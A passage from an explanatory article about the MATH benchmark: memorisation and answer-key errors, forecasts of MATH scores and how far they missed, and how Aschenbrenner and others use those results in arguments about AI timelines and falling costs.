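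Another experiment supports the idea that a familiar method can mislead models. When the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly all the models improved on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the example helped models solve some problems but led them to fail others they had solved without it, and most models gained less than 5 points overall.

*ReverseMath* (2026) describes a way to change the reasoning a problem requires without writing each new problem by hand. The method hides a number in the original problem, supplies the answer and asks for the hidden number. For instance, a question about the area of a 3-by-5 rectangle would become one that gives the area as 15 and one side as 3, then asks for the other side. A program can check the new answer, but working backwards can be harder than working forwards, so a lower score would not necessarily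 mean that a model had memorised the original answers.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of MATH's official answers are wrong. Srivastava and colleagues found a problem that asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2. Both −2 and 1 work, but the answer key lists only x = 1. Some models gave the same wrong answer, but their answers no longer matched the key when the problem was altered and the key corrected. This suggests memorisation, although a model could also miss −2 through a common mistake.

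The best estimates of how often benchmark questions are faulty come from GSM8K. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions in a random sample of 1,000 problems, or about 2%. It checked only problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key, so it would have missed any error that o3 shared. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 16 more invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier revision had missed. That revision came from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), which cleaned up fifteen popular benchmarks and found that errors in the keys were hiding real failures by the models.

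If 2% of the answers in the MATH-500 key were wrong, a perfect mathematician would miss about 10 problems and score 98%. GPT-5 missed three. Either MATH-500 has fewer errors than GSM8K, or the evaluator's version corrected some of them, or the model reproduced some of the wrong answers. A difference of a few problems between two models at this level may not reflect a difference in mathematical ability.

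Faulty grading software can distort scores more than errors in the answer key. The 2026 contamination experiment used a popular testing program from the research group EleutherAI until the researchers noticed that it marked only about 70% of MATH's reference solutions correct. They warn that some MATH scores the program produced before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

### Competitions after training

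Models also do well on problems written after they were trained, which is the main reply to worries about memorisation. MathArena tests them on recent competitions to avoid memorised answers, and Gemini earned a gold-medal score on the new problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Even Wu and colleagues credit Qwen2.5 with strong results on the 2025 AIME and LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of memorisation.

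High scores on new competitions are good evidence that a model hasn't memorised the answers, but weaker evidence that it hasn't over-practised the methods, because contest writers reuse familiar ideas and a model may have seen thousands of similar problems. Over-practice explains the olympiad result less easily, since that required full proofs. The olympiad result and o1-mini's steady score when the numbers in problems were changed make memorised answers an unlikely explanation for the highest MATH scores. For smaller models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a MATH-500 score on its own is poor evidence of ability.

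## Forecasts scored against results, and MATH in arguments about AI timelines

In August 2021, when the record on MATH was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt paid a crowd of forecasters to predict how fast it would rise. Steinhardt is a machine-learning professor at Berkeley and a co-author of the benchmark. Within a year the record was far above the forecast. People have cited the forecasting error ever since in arguments about AI timelines, meaning how soon AI will be able to do most of the work people do.

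### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. It covered MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and two computer-vision tests. Forecasters predicted what the best score on each benchmark would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, with more money for the later ones. Forecasters entered probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check how close their central guess came and whether the result fell inside the range they thought likely.

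A score counted only if it appeared in a published paper or an official company announcement. Models could write out their steps and train on anything except the test set, but they could not use a calculator or run code. The ban on calculators and code became explicit only in early 2022. It matches the rules of the original contests and excludes the 84.3% that GPT-4 Code Interpreter reached in August 2023.

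| 30 June | Forecast from 2021 | Best result by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% (Minerva) |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% (GPT-4, majority voting) |
| 2024 | 31% | 91.1% or more (specialised Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| 2025 | 52% | 94.8% or more (o1) |

OpenAI's 78.2% from May 2023 did not count because the grading model behind it had trained on test problems. The last two rows are developers' figures and may not meet every rule of the contest. The main doubt is about OpenAI's o1, which may also have trained on test problems. The forecasting site Metaculus seems to have accepted o1's score anyway. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021), a similar question on that site, resolved at 94.8%.

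The 2021 forecasts seemed high at the time. Steinhardt wrote that he was surprised to see 52% for 2025, and that the top of his own range might not have reached 50%. Eli Lifland, who took part in the forecasting and published his predictions, also expected slower progress than the crowd did.

### Why the 2022 forecast missed

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hypermind forecasters thought any score above 20% in June 2022 was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%.

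Hypermind's website may explain part of the miss, because it capped how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were. Lifland complained about the cap, but he also thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better tool.

The forecasters also had very little evidence. The only published results were for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and hardly anyone had tried to improve on them. Low scores could therefore mean that the problems were beyond language models, or just that nobody had found a good way to use the models yet. One reader of Steinhardt's results, admitting to hindsight, argued that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance. Scores had risen quickly before on LAMBADA, a language test, where the best went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The lack of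 evidence seems the best explanation of the miss, but it doesn't excuse the forecasters, who could have seen how little there was.

Google released Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had waited one more day, the official record would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. When one paper can move the record by 43 points, the accuracy of a forecast for a single day can depend heavily on release dates. After a delay, Minerva would still have exceeded the crowd's 21% forecast for the following year.

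A separate forecast suggests that the progress really was surprising. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH record in 2026. They used a tool that allowed a distribution of any shape. Minerva's 50.3% fell at about their 75th percentile, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be higher four years after Minerva. Neither Hypermind's cap nor a one-day coincidence can explain why their forecast was so low.

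The result on MMLU was also far above the predicted range, at 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%, and video recognition improved somewhat faster than expected. But image classifiers improved more slowly than expected at resisting pictures altered to fool them. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk to researchers working on AI and mathematics, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted".

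### Later forecasts did better, mostly

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, after an hour's work with his research group. At the pace of progress since March 2021, the record would have reached about 85%. Progress on a benchmark usually slows after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He also estimated the gains from possible improvements, such as a better way of choosing among a model's answers, and again got 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of almost no progress, moved a little towards the Metaculus forecast, and settled on a median of 73%, with an 80% chance that the record would be between 55% and 90%.

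The result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and in *AI forecasting two years in* he calls his forecast a slight overestimate. The disqualified 78.2% would have fallen at roughly the 65th percentile, which is also unremarkable. Hypermind's crowd had a median of about 64%, and the result was within its range. The Metaculus crowd was a little too optimistic, with a median of 76.3% on *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* and the middle half of the forecast between 70.7% and 79.5%. On MMLU, however, Hypermind's forecasts were far too low for the second year running.

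The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, asked about MATH scores in 2024. Its 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was a score of 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored, though they later raised it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the MATH outcome that occurred, and domain experts gave it 21.4%. Both groups were further off on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave that a 2.3% probability and experts gave it 8.6%.

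When a single event forecast at 9.3% happens, it proves little, because about one in eleven such events should happen. But across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups seem to have tended to underestimate AI. The four results are not independent evidence of this, however, because much the same advances in language models drove them all.

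Across all 38 questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, so this result doesn't show that the experts were better forecasters in general. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and people's estimates of long-term risks. A correct forecast about MATH is therefore little reason to put more trust in someone's estimate of, for example, the risk of human extinction.

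Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress over 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark than MATH, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They had a good starting point, because OpenAI's o3 had recently raised the record from 2% to 24%. Their forecasts for other tests were less accurate. They were too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks, predicting 62% when the best score was 82%, and too high on a set of programming tasks, predicting 88% when it was 80.9%.

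Always guessing higher than the experts would have worked well in 2022, but not every year since, because some later forecasts were too high. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantitative measures in *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of very fast progress, advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Cotra, by contrast, reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March one of her January forecasts, about how long a software task AI could complete, already looked too conservative.

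### Aschenbrenner's sceptics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made MATH part of a well-known argument for short timelines. In June 2024 he published an essay, *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He uses AGI to mean a system that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

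Aschenbrenner adds up three kinds of progress. Computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each grow about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude). The third is "unhobbling", his term for gains from techniques, such as chain of thought, that get more out of an existing model. He expects the four years after GPT-4 to bring another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

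Aschenbrenner uses MATH as an example of skeptics being wrong about AI progress. He writes that the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% within a year and then to over 90%, although "a survey of ML researchers predicted minimal progress over the coming years". His footnote to that claim quotes Steinhardt's recollection that at least one colleague had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, but it cites no survey.

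The chart beside the passage shows the Hypermind forecasts, which came from professional forecasters. Its caption adds that the median machine-learning researcher was even more pessimistic, which was Steinhardt's inference. He thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and even he had found the forecasts aggressive, so he reasoned that his colleagues would probably have done worse. This may well be right, but it is a guess about what they would have said, and he stated plainly that he had no registered predictions to check it against. The professional forecasters expected 52% by 2025, more than seven times the 2021 record, so they were predicting much more than minimal progress.

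*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the claim that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. But it also reports that the 2023 result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, which means that Steinhardt, an expert, predicted slightly too much progress. When he reviewed the 2023 results, he wrote that they reversed his earlier impression, since the experts had now done better than the generalists.

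In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) argues against the wider claim that sceptics of deep learning, the method behind all these models, keep being wrong. He points to problems that had persisted for years, such as models making things up. A list of the sceptics' failed predictions leaves out the ones that held. But some of his examples have become less convincing. He wrote in August 2024 that language models can't reason, a month before OpenAI announced o1 and a year before Gemini's olympiad proofs.

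### Did Minerva prove the 2021 paper wrong?

Aschenbrenner also quotes the MATH paper's statement that progress would probably need new algorithms, and interprets it as a belief that only "fundamental new breakthroughs" would be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the narrower claim that adding parameters alone would be impractical if the trend continued.

Minerva's results mostly support the 2021 argument that increasing model size alone would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. Minerva's base model, PaLM, had gained only about 4 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, it would have needed around 3 × 10¹⁹ parameters to reach 40%, far fewer than the 10³⁵ estimated in 2021 but still tens of millions of times as many as PaLM had. Minerva passed 40% through mathematical training data, worked steps and voting among sampled answers.

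Chain-of-thought prompting and voting over many answers were new ways of using a language model, but they were simple and arrived within about a year of the MATH paper. Whether they count as "new algorithmic advancements" is partly a matter of taste. The paper gave no date, but anyone who took it to mean that MATH would stay hard for a long time was wrong.

MATH is an awkward example for Aschenbrenner's advice to trust the trendlines, because the trendline available in 2021, accuracy against model size, would have produced the worst forecast of all. The rise in MATH scores fits his idea of unhobbling much better, but that is the part of his argument with the least data to extrapolate from.

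### The falling price of 50%

Aschenbrenner uses MATH again to show how quickly AI gets cheaper. He estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% fell nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years. He gives the two-step calculation in a footnote.

**From Minerva to GPT-4.** Minerva needed 64 answers per problem to reach 50.3%, while GPT-4 scored 52.9% in early 2023. Sixty-four answers don't cost 64 times as much as one, because the computer can process the prompt once and reuse it. If the prompt makes up two-thirds of the cost of a single answer and the output one-third, the cost of 64 answers is

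2/3 + 64 × 1/3 = 22

times the cost of one. Aschenbrenner uses 20. To be cautious, he leaves out a friend's estimate that Minerva's underlying model also cost two to three times as much to run as GPT-4.

**From GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash.** Flash, a small Google model from 2024, scored 54.9% on MATH. It cost $0.35 per million input tokens and $1.05 per million output tokens, compared with $30 and $60 for GPT-4, making it about 85 times cheaper for input and 57 times cheaper for output. Aschenbrenner lowers his estimate to 30 times cheaper, in case Flash writes longer answers.

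Multiplying 20 by 30 gives 600, which he rounds up to nearly 1,000. With his less cautious inputs (64 answers, a model two to three times as expensive, and the full difference in price), the fall would be between 7,000-fold and 16,000-fold. So 600 is a low estimate by his own figures, though nobody outside Google knew what Minerva cost to run.

The fall in cost was clearly large, but its causes are harder to identify. The factor of 20 comes entirely from no longer needing 64 attempts. The factor of 30 comes from list prices, which also depend on chips, competition and how much profit a company wants to make. Contamination could also lower the price of reaching 50% by raising cheap models' scores.

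A 600-fold fall in under two years is also about three times as fast, in orders of magnitude per year, as the algorithmic progress Aschenbrenner assumes in his forecast. He takes his rate from studies of image recognition and language modelling, and he warns that savings in running a model may not match savings in training one. His 2027 date does not depend on the MATH calculation.

### From test scores to work

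In a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper, Cotra draws a more modest lesson from the 2022 miss, arguing that more surprises were likely and that researchers should put their forecasts on record. She acknowledges that their benchmark forecasts had already improved, but worries that they still misjudged practical abilities. Experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. She asks for forecasts of what AI will do "in the real world, not just on benchmarks".

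The main objection to using MATH in timeline arguments is that its problems are very unlike most jobs. Each problem is short, contains everything needed to solve it and has one answer that a program can check. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton thinks it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s, AI will be far better than people at mathematics but worse than them at most office jobs. He sets aside the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. The mathematical half of his scenario already looks realistic. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra describes AI proving dozens of specialist theorems, and reconsiders her January prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year.

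People can therefore agree about future test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so more accurate forecasts of mathematics scores won't settle that kind of disagreement. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later.

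The best reply is that customers are spending much more on AI than expected. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Companies would be unlikely to spend that much on systems that were only good at tests. But a tool can be worth a lot of money without being able to take over a whole job, so this is only a partial answer to the objection.

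Aschenbrenner had expected even more. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do* (March 2026) found that his clearest miss was on revenue. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the most generous estimate was $60 billion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (June 2026) rates his forecasts of computing power, investment and general ability as on track. It marks him wrong on open-weight models, which he expected to fade but which were only three to six months behind. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis for Harris's evaluation and helped research and draft the scorecard, so the two are less independent than they look. The scorecard leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 undecided, because no AI had yet shown that it could carry out a research project from start to finish on its own.
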